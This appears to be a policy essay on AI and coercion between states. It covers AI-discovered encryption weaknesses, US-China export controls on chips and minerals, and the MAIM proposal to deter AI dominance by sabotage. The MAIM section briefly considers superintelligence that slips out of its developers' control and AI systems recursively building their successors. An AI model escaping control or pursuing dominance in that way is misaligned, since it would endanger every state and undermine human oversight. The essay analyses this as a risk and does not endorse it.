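In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), a study of secret military capabilities, Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that a state has more reason to reveal a capability if it has others that could do the same job, or if its rival would struggle to respond. AI could help a state meet the first condition. If its AI kept finding new flaws in a rival's systems, the state could reveal one as proof and threaten to use the next. The rival would then have to judge whether its own AI could find the remaining flaws first.

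A state that keeps the capability secret may still find it extremely useful for spying, or for brute force once a war has begun. But a danger cannot influence a rival that does not know about it. The rival may even start a conflict it would otherwise have avoided, which is how private information leads to war in Fearon's model.

### The encryption findings of late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced a real discovery of this kind in a joint statement on 5 December 2026. They said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the US government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and kept their methods and exact timelines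 secret. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, relays a New York Times report that Anthropic knew of one weakness by October and OpenAI reproduced it in November.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that AI companies believed they could plausibly break some encryption in current use if they had enough computing power, though they had not yet done so. American officials therefore knew of a possible route to a very powerful secret capability, but there is no public evidence that they threatened anyone with it. Instead, three US agencies publicly disclosed on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some current encryption, though these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On the same day, the National Security Agency (NSA), which both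 breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer standards.

The government had a strong reason to give up some of its secrecy, because American banks, companies and agencies also rely on widely used encryption. Officials could hardly warn all of them without warning everyone else. Xinhua's *美人工智能企业说将加快向后量子密码迁移* (2026) gave Chinese readers the main points of the companies' statement within a day, including the advice on what to replace.

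The warning also gave up more of the advantage of secrecy than its vague wording might suggest. A target that hears only a hint about an ordinary software flaw may not know what to fix. In this case a replacement already exists, so anyone can switch to it without learning how the weakness works. By withholding their methods, the companies make an attack harder for others to copy, but they do not slow down a government that wants to protect itself.

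Repairs will still take time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, and many organisations will be slower. The NSA warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). It also says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. New encryption cannot protect a message that a spy agency has already copied, so the usual dilemma is weaker here. A state that learned to read its rival's old messages could publish a few as proof and threaten to release the rest. But it would struggle to offer assurance, because the rival could never be certain that the state had destroyed its copies after getting what it wanted.

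The first state to find such weaknesses also might not have them to itself for long. Two American companies found theirs separately. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a project in which researchers in Finland and China compiled 556 security findings about proposed new Chinese encryption standards. They credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, and a Z.ai model contributed to 56 of the 63. The work shows that Chinese laboratories are using AI to look for similar weaknesses, but it does not show that they could match the American discoveries, because the standards tested were experimental designs.

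Theft could close the gap faster. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the American work, and that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause it, though it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA has since disputed reports that it requested a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, but they oppose slowing legitimate research, citing cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that a slowdown would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

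## Withholding chips, computing power and minerals

The United States and China have put pressure on each other mainly by withholding exports. The US government began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. The following summer the Chinese government started requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Each government has since tightened, suspended and renewed its controls in response to the other.

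### How dependence becomes leverage

Any trade gives buyer and seller some hold over each other. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why a few states have a much stronger hold than the rest. Companies seeking efficiency tend to route their business through a few intermediaries, or hubs, because a network is more useful when everybody else is on it. Once that happens, a company that leaves a hub on its own puts itself at a serious disadvantage. A state with legal authority over the hub can then watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out of it (the "chokepoint effect").

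The state also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub. In Farrell and Newman's account, the United States and its allies can make SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange transfers, hand over information and exclude other countries' banks. On the internet, the US government can collect information from American companies but has no legal means of cutting other states off. China has recently created such legal means. Its general regulations on exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, took effect on 1 December 2024, two days before it banned exports of several minerals to the United States.

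Farrell and Newman's theory fits chips better than minerals. They exclude commodities that many suppliers sell, and they treat a buyer's dependence on a single seller as an older, simpler kind of power. China's position in some minerals is an extreme case of this simpler power. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The chip bottleneck spans several countries, and the US government gets much of its authority from a rule under which it claims jurisdiction over foreign-made chips made with American technology.

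A country can more easily withhold a good when doing so costs it little. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports could reduce American output by $3.4 billion, many times what China earned by selling the metals to the United States. Withholding chips costs much more. When the US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge on that one product.

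### Weakening a rival or extracting a concession

US chip controls aim both to weaken China and to win concessions from it, and these aims conflict. Suppose a chip ban is worth 30 to the US government because it slows Chinese AI, but costs 10 in lost sales. Lifting the ban would then leave the government 20 worse off, so it would do so only for a concession worth more than 20. If Chinese officials value an end to the ban at 40, both sides would gain from exchanging it for a promise of steady mineral supplies that is worth 25 to the Americans and would, on its own, leave the Chinese officials 15 worse off.

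If slowing Chinese AI were worth 200 to the US government, China probably could not offer enough to get the ban lifted. If the ban did nothing for American security, the US government would gain 10 by dropping it, and Chinese officials who knew this could wait for that to happen. A control is therefore useful in bargaining only if the government that imposed it would be content to keep it but would lift it for a good enough offer.

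A control that a government trades away was not a fixed security need. If American officials lift a ban in return for soybean purchases worth 5 to them, they value the ban's net benefit to security at less than 5, whatever they said when they introduced it. The Dutch or Japanese government may accept losses for its own toolmakers to meet a shared danger, but it has less reason to if it thinks the US government will later trade the export restrictions for farm sales.

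A government can get around the problem by using separate measures for separate purposes. China's December 2024 announcement has two clauses. One bans dual-use exports to American military users or for military purposes. The other generally bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to anyone in the United States, and tightens reviews of graphite exports. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the government suspended the second clause but kept the military ban. The separation is imperfect, because once gallium reaches a civilian buyer in the United States, Chinese officials cannot easily tell where it goes next.

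### Threats and responses since December 2024

On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration restricted exports of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, and blacklisted about 140 more companies. China announced its mineral ban the next day. It made no explicit demand, and the US government kept its controls, so the ban worked at first only as retaliation. Prices of the banned minerals rose steeply outside China, but some shipments still reached the United States through other countries. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the United States had imported more antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico in five months than in nearly all of the previous three years.

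In April 2025 President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, and the tariffs soon reached 145%. The Chinese government wanted them removed. It responded with tariffs of its own, and on 4 April it began requiring licences to export seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them. By May China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford had to stop production at a Chicago plant for a week, and the controls hurt Chinese exporters too. At talks in Geneva that month both governments cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points. The Straits Times credits the mineral controls with helping to make the US government back down, but Trump was also under pressure from financial markets, which had reacted badly to the tariffs.

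The licences came slowly even after Geneva, and in late May American officials held back chip-design software and jet-engine parts. In London in June, each side agreed to release what it was withholding. In July the US government also let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, three months after stopping them on security grounds. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." By the reasoning above, either the H20 had never been a serious danger or the government had accepted some security risk in exchange for magnets.

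The next round of controls was broader. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to any company at least half-owned by a listed one, which covered thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced that products made anywhere in the world would need a Chinese licence if they contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. This closely imitated the American rule on foreign-made chips. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. When he met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, both governments suspended their new controls for a year. Trump also cut one set of tariffs by 10 percentage points, and China agreed to buy soybeans and suspended the civilian part of its December 2024 mineral ban.

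The Busan agreement mostly returned the two sides to their September positions, but China had now used a threat to get the US government to suspend a technology control it had presented as a national security measure. China gave up less than it seemed to, because it kept the licensing system from April 2025 and officials could use it to slow shipments again without announcing anything.

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a considerably stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department began considering licences case by case the following month. The US government announced no Chinese concession in return. Reuters reported that month that Chinese customs officials were telling agents the chips were not permitted, so for a time Chinese officials were blocking chips that the US was willing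 to license.

The two governments kept the truce going through 2026 with short extensions. On 23 September Bessent, the treasury secretary, moved its expiry from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027 to allow time for a bigger deal he hoped to reach, as ChinaTechNews's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports. He said that China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm products. Leaders meeting that week agreed on an AI safety channel and planned to discuss reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). A two-month extension preserves each side's threat, because either can let the deal lapse without breaking it. It also gives companies on both sides little reason to stop looking for other suppliers.

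### The November 2026 rule and China's answer

Chinese developers had used restricted chips without importing them by renting time on chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US Commerce Department rule, restricts this practice. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. It exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

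Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to roughly 760 H200 chips. That is a tiny fraction of what a leading developer uses to train a model. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting one customer's work among them. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

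The rule's stated purpose is to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models. This is denial rather than coercion, because the Chinese government doesn't have to do anything in response. The rule is coercive towards other countries, however. US officials think chips are especially likely to be diverted from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips there, with an exception for American-owned companies. The US also threatens any government that tolerates evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export-control system.

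China's Commerce Ministry said that the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of unspecified countermeasures, but then took no damaging action. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported on 24 November that the ministry would extend the suspension of its mineral ban from 27 November to 27 January 2027. Shortly afterwards, a Chinese airline subsidiary announced an order for 50 Boeing jets. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce and retained "a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further."

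So far, neither side has yielded over the November rule. The United States imposed a serious restriction without losing its mineral supplies, though Chinese officials may be waiting to see how strictly it is enforced. Xi also has reasons to keep relations calm, because a Communist Party leadership congress is due in 2027 and another meeting with Trump is planned for December.

Reports conflict on how the Shenzhen summit affected the truce. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the two sides agreed to maintain the truce, which expires in January. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) says the meeting produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. Both could be true if the leaders promised only to honour the truce until it expires. Six days after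 the summit, The Straits Times still gave 10 January as the expiry date for tariff relief and the pause on rare-earth controls. Neither government appears to have announced an extension beyond January. Analysts in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) say the new end date for the suspension roughly matches that of the truce. It falls 17 days later, which would let Chinese officials see whether the Americans renew the truce before deciding about gallium.

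### How often economic threats succeed

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, is the standard collection of sanctions cases. The 2007 edition covers 204 episodes since the First World War, and they judge sanctions at least partly successful in 34% of them. The success rate is 51% when the sanctioning government wanted a modest change of policy, and about 30% when it wanted to weaken the target's armed forces or change some other major policy.

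Robert Pape thought even 34% was far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he reviewed the 40 cases, out of 115, that an earlier edition had counted as successes, and accepted only five. He concluded that force had settled 18 of the others, found no evidence that the target had conceded in eight, and classed six as ordinary trade disputes. Kimberly Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions could replace war, a harder test than whether they contributed to a result. Pape's exclusion of trade disputes matters for chips and minerals because several of the concessions of 2025 were made in such disputes.

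Such counts miss many of the threats that worked, as Schelling's argument implies. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that targets that will concede usually do so before sanctions begin, so the targets on a list of imposed sanctions are mostly the stubborn ones.

*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) explains why adversaries are poor targets for sanctions. A government that expects more disputes with a rival worries that conceding now will weaken its position in the next one and make it look weak to the rival. Allies worry less about this and concede more readily, although governments are more eager to impose sanctions on adversaries. The record since 2024 largely fits this pattern. The United States and China got tariff cuts, purchases and temporary suspensions from each other, but neither got the other to change its AI programme. American officials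 obtained more lasting restrictions from the Dutch and Japanese governments than from the Chinese government.

### What the controls do to the compute gap

The November rule could deny Chinese developers a large share of their computing power. The Straits Times cites forecasts by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented overseas data centres would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. If the US government stopped both and Chinese developers found no replacement, they would be left with about 60% of the computing power they would otherwise have had.

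Smuggling may already have been substantial. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, says its data show that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total ended up in China. At around 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be about a million chips of the H100 generation.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, compares how two American policies would affect the compute gap between the United States and China. It defines the gap as the AI compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute that Chinese firms can use, at home or abroad. In the first scenario, Trump makes deals with China and lets its firms rent American compute through the big US cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress strictly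 enforce the controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraw the H200 licences. The size of the gap in 2030 depends heavily on whether China expands its own chip production.

| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals, with access through US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement, no H200 licences | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

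The note estimates a 6-fold compute gap, which strict enforcement would double. That would mean halving China's compute, slightly more than the 40% loss implied by the Institute for Progress figures. The H200 sales could explain the difference, although the two groups may count compute differently.

The most important question is whether strict controls speed up Chinese production. If production grows at the same pace whatever the US government does, strict enforcement leaves a larger gap in 2030, at 17 times instead of 5 if growth is slow, or 5 times instead of 3 if it is fast. But if strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly, and generous sales would have kept it slow, the gap in 2030 is 5 times under either policy. Strict enforcement would then give the United States a larger gap in 2027 but not in 2030.

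Rhodium Group expects US policy to be a muddled mix of the two. It thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology advisers at the White House will stop the government from committing to either, while China continues to work towards self-reliance.

### How leverage decays

A cut-off hurts most at the start, before the target has adjusted. Suppose a customer would lose 12 in the first month without its supply, and would need a year of steady work to replace the supplier completely. If the monthly loss falls evenly to zero over that year, the total loss is about 72, so the customer should comply with a demand if complying means losing 50. If it can find new suppliers in six months, the total loss is about 36 and it should refuse.

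Stockpiles reduce a supplier's leverage by more than their size suggests. If the customer had six months' supply and began replacing the supplier on the day of the cut-off, it would avoid the six worst months. Its total loss would be only 18, so the stockpile would remove three-quarters of the leverage. Each threat also gives the customer a reason to start stockpiling.

Leverage that has weakened can also recover. In 2010, when China mined about 97% of the world's rare earths, shipments to Japan stopped for several weeks during a dispute over Japan's arrest of a fishing boat captain. The Chinese government denied ordering an embargo. Prices soared, the Japanese government financed the Australian producer Lynas, and China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60% over the following years. But prices then collapsed as Chinese supplies returned, and the main American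 producer, Molycorp, went bankrupt in 2015. Ten years later, China could still halt an American car plant by withholding rare earths. In July 2025 the US government guaranteed a minimum price to Molycorp's successor, MP Materials, so that cheap Chinese supplies could not drive it out of business too.

The argument for selling chips to China follows the same logic with the roles reversed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and others argue that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing. Chinese developers who can buy good American chips have less reason to use worse ones from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer. Huawei then earns less and learns less from its customers. Farrell and Newman's account of why hubs persist gives this some support, since developers who have written their software for Nvidia's chips find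 it hard to switch.

Those who want strict controls, including Anthropic, answer that the United States has only a short time to use its lead in compute. They expect AI systems to increasingly take over the work of improving AI, and they think anything that gives China compute during that period could end the American lead. Some add that American developers can risk slowing down only if Chinese developers do too. Scissors and Wong (2026) argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that the US government cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

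The evidence on Chinese dependence is mixed. Chinese companies have rented and smuggled Nvidia chips at considerable trouble and expense, so they evidently still need them. But their government has discouraged purchases even when Washington allowed them, and a market will not stay dependent on a good product if the buyer's government is determined to replace the supplier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, describes Huawei as increasingly central to Chinese AI now that American rules and companies are closing off smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models all at once. Huang's side would predict this, but it is also roughly what Chinese planners were aiming for anyway, so it does not show how much difference the controls made.

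Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He would combine narrower restrictions with sustained domestic investment. On this view, export controls give the United States only temporary leverage.

Selling chips and renting them out give very different leverage, though both camps tend to treat them as the same thing. A chip that Nvidia has delivered to Beijing goes on working for years, and the US government can threaten only to stop the next shipment. An American cloud company can end a customer's access within minutes. It can also see how much computing the customer is using, which gives the US government something like Farrell and Newman's panopticon as well as a chokepoint. If dependence is the goal, access through American cloud companies would create it better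 than exports of the H200. The drawback, as Rhodium's first scenario shows, is that Chinese developers would have far more compute in the years before anyone used the threat to cut them off.

Even then, someone would have to be willing to impose a cut-off. Cloud companies with large Chinese contracts would lobby against it, as Nvidia has, and Chinese officials would take that into account.

### Divided governments

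The November rule came out of an open struggle within the US government. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, was under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department had paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's export-control bureau, and that it had delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months despite pressure from Bessent and others. Huang resigned in November amid a scandal over his ties to a Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia reinstated him within weeks after Trump lobbied for his return. The department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November.

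The Bureau of Industry and Security itself made the split public. Its press release for the new rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually for an agency, describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff.

This weakens the rule as a threat, because the bureau that has to enforce it may not want to. Suppose a data centre operator in Malaysia earns 30 from serving Chinese customers without a licence and would lose 100 if caught. It will stop if it thinks the probability of enforcement is above 30%. After reading about Megaspeed, it might well think the probability is lower than that.

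It weakens promises as well. Chinese officials thought they had an understanding with Trump, but his administration tightened the chip controls a few days before he met Xi. Bessent's Treasury was responsible for both the trade truce and the rule, so a hawkish faction upsetting the negotiators does not fully explain the timing. Courts and legislators can also change what a president can threaten or offer. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them, which removed threats he had used the year before. Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation on chips, and a law would be harder for Trump to trade away.

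In November, however, the confusion may have helped the Americans. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said that Beijing recognised that US agencies have "different practices" and was being patient while they decided what they wanted. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought the Chinese found Trump's support for Huang very reassuring. If Chinese officials had believed the US government was united behind the rule, they would have had more reason to let the mineral suspension expire instead of waiting. The confusion helps the Americans only as long as Chinese officials think the doves might win.

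### States in the middle

The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips. This gives the Dutch government considerable leverage, but more over the US government than over China's. Suppose China would lose 40 units if every toolmaking country withheld its machines, but only 5 if one of them kept selling. The last country to join the ban then decides whether China loses the other 35, so the US government badly needs its cooperation.

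The US government has its own leverage over ASML, whose machines contain American parts. This has led to a series of compromises. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and in 2023 it began to restrict some older models. When the US government extended its controls on foreign-made chip tools in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had agreed to run their own controls. ASML still made more than a third of its sales in China that year.

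A country that controls the supply of one critical product can still depend on other countries for others. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars, because it feared that the owner would move technology and production out of Europe. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of its chips. Carmakers soon warned of shortages, and some cut production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, after China began to allow exports again. The Dutch could have threatened to stop ASML's engineers from servicing machines in Chinese factories, but they did not do so publicly. Such a threat would have put a third of ASML's sales at risk in a dispute over a much smaller company, and China would probably not have believed it.

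It would take years for any other company to replace the advanced chips that Taiwan's TSMC makes. But the Taiwanese government depends on the United States for weapons and possibly for its survival, so it can hardly threaten to withhold chips from American buyers. It has tried this on a weaker country. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which was trying to move Taiwan's representative office out of the capital. It suspended the restrictions two days later, when South Africa offered talks.

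The United States is meanwhile trying to depend less on Taiwan. In 2025 Taiwanese officials refused a proposal to make half of America's chips in the United States. But in January 2026 Taiwan agreed that its companies would invest $250 billion in the United States in return for lower US tariffs. Every advanced factory that TSMC builds in Arizona reduces what the United States would lose if factories in Taiwan stopped production. Many Taiwanese think that potential loss helps protect the island from attack.

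The US State Department set up a group called Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel were among the first to sign its non-binding declaration. The Netherlands attended the first meeting without signing, and Taiwan took part as a guest. Such a coalition makes it more effective to withhold goods from China, which then has fewer other suppliers. But it also makes bargaining harder, because a promise to lift a restriction means little unless every member keeps it.

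Singapore's experience shows that membership guarantees little. Less than a year after it signed, the November 2026 rule listed it among the countries from which chips were likely to leak, and Singaporean companies now need American licences that neighbouring US-owned companies do not. Southeast Asian governments, unlike the Dutch or the Taiwanese, hold nothing that Washington would struggle to replace. They can offer land, electricity and a convenient location, but data centre companies can find those in many places.

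## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI programme

Export controls can slow a rival's AI development, but some strategists want governments to be ready to damage the AI projects themselves. The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put forward in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for AI dominance, and they think the fear of sabotage could deter every state from trying.

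### The case for MAIM

The argument starts from the danger of a rival's superintelligence. A rival that kept control of it might develop weapons that left other states defenceless, and if the rival lost control, the AI could threaten everyone, including the rival's allies. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that American assurances of peaceful use would not comfort Russian leaders. Fearon doubts that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, which counts against the premise that other states would be defenceless, but MAIM only requires leaders to be frightened enough to act.

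The gap between rivals matters more than how advanced either of them is. Hendrycks has accepted that states would have less reason to attack if they were confident that the gap would stay small. He and Adam Khoja expect the gap to widen fastest in an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors.

MAIM also depends on AI projects being easy to find and damage, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that they are. The leading developers use billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that it would be hard to put them underground. Most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer needs to stay ahead. Intelligence agencies and military cyber units already spy on rivals' technology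 and prepare to disrupt it. A government that understood this would not make a bid for dominance, because it would expect its rivals to wreck the attempt before it succeeded.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney asked whether this was a prediction or a recommendation. Hendrycks replied that his paper could have been clearer and that he meant both. He thinks AI projects are vulnerable today and that states have reasons to attack them, and he recommends that states keep the projects vulnerable as the technology changes.

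In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney later estimated the odds that the prediction would come true. He gives a 70% chance that Chinese leaders would expect to lose nearly all their power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If they expected this, he sees a 60% chance that they would launch attacks that set American AI back by at least six months, and if they did so, a 60% chance that the US government would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are one researcher's guesses, and they leave out the outcome Schelling would have liked best, in which American leaders hold back because they expect attacks, so no attack happens.

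### The ladder and the measures meant to steady it

The proposed responses form an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with covert sabotage gives the rival a chance to stop and lets the attacking government find out whether a mild measure is enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect deterrence through threats of sabotage to be stable without further work. They want governments to explain which AI projects would alarm them and what they might do in response. They suggest building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want governments to agree on inspections, possibly with the help of AI, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots for consumers.

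Their most unusual advice is that states should avoid hardening AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. This fits badly with their aim of keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, because a laboratory that a foreign intelligence service can easily enter may also be easy for criminals to rob. Governments could reduce the conflict by admitting each other's inspectors while keeping everyone else out, but they would have to trust the inspectors not to steal anything.

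### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence works through retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on the race to AGI, expresses the logic in a formula. Suppose a nuclear first strike has a probability π of disarming the enemy, which wins the attacker a prize *V*. If it fails, the enemy's retaliation costs the attacker *D*. The strike itself costs *I* either way. Attacking is worthwhile only if

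π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* > 0, which means *V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, an attacker with a 50% chance of success needs a prize worth more than 1,020, and an attacker with a 10% chance needs one worth more than 9,100. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make attacking unattractive, so each side can safely wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that waiting is not safe in a race to AGI, because the winner would face a rival too weak to retaliate, and if the winner's AI went out of control, it would ruin both states.

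MAIM is an attempt to restore deterrence by threatening to sabotage an AI project before it is finished. It works mainly by denial, because the racing state expects to fail, whereas nuclear deterrence works by punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They think it unhelpful to judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, as Wildeford and Delaney do when they object that retaliation would be unreliable and attackers hard to identify. MAIM requires no retaliation, and a state may fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. It also needs to last only some years, until governments can set up something easier to verify.

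But a government that relies on MAIM has to judge correctly, perhaps many times, that a project is dangerous and not yet finished, whereas one that relies on nuclear retaliation can wait until an attack has unmistakably happened. Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM makes striking first the normal response, while peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain from doing so.

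Anonymous attacks also have a drawback that Hendrycks and Khoja don't discuss. Elsewhere in their essay, they say that early, limited sabotage can warn a rival that it has crossed a line. That works only if the rival knows that the failure was sabotage, and preferably who was responsible. If its engineers blame a broken training run on faulty hardware, they will repair the hardware and carry on.

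### A threat or a warning?

In Schelling's terms, a government that says it will sabotage a rival's AI programme is giving a warning if it would want to follow through, and making a threat if it would rather not. Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotage as self-defence, which suggests that such a statement is a warning. If they are right, the government needs no special commitment to be believed.

Whether they are right depends on the attack and on what the government believes. Suppose a government would lose 500 if its rival dominated it, and 1,000 in a war. A cyberattack has a 30% chance of stopping the rival's project and a 1% risk of starting a war, while a missile strike has a 60% chance and a 20% risk. The expected benefit of either attack is 500 multiplied by the chance of domination and by the chance of stopping the project.

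| Attack | Expected loss from war | Benefit if domination is 5% likely | If 50% likely | If 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 10 | 7.5 | 75 | 135 |
| Missile strike | 200 | 15 | 150 | 270 |

A government that puts the chance of domination at 50% would want to launch the cyberattack but not the missile strike. Announcing the cyberattack is therefore a warning, while announcing the missile strike is a threat, which the rival may think is a bluff. If the government put the chance at 90%, it would want to launch either attack, and at 5% it would launch neither.

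A MAIM warning is therefore credible only if the rival thinks the government giving it expects to be dominated. Mazarr, writing in early 2026, saw little sign of this expectation in Washington or Beijing. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, and most reports on Chinese experts found that they saw the competition as gradual, with widespread use of AI counting as much as having the best model. Wildeford and Delaney add that governments regard training a model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unthinkable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change, arguing that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. But governments accepted nuclear deterrence after seeing what the bombs did to two cities, whereas under MAIM they would have to act on a danger that nobody has yet seen.

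### Red lines that are hard to draw

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, lists conditions for a deterrent in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The rival must be unable to reach the result the deterring state fears without crossing the red line. The deterring state must also be able to explain the line clearly and see when the rival crosses it.

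Abecassis argues that a line at fully automated AI research fails these tests. It comes so late that a government may have almost no time to react. AI's share of the work also rises gradually, so a rival can approach the line by salami tactics. A company that trains a model to write software will probably make it better at AI research too, even unintentionally. Even developers cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign spy is unlikely to know more than they do. A model's abilities can also increase after training.

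Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation by themselves is a clear enough case. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals didn't specify how destructive, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Governments could similarly start with a vague line and clarify it through regular talks.

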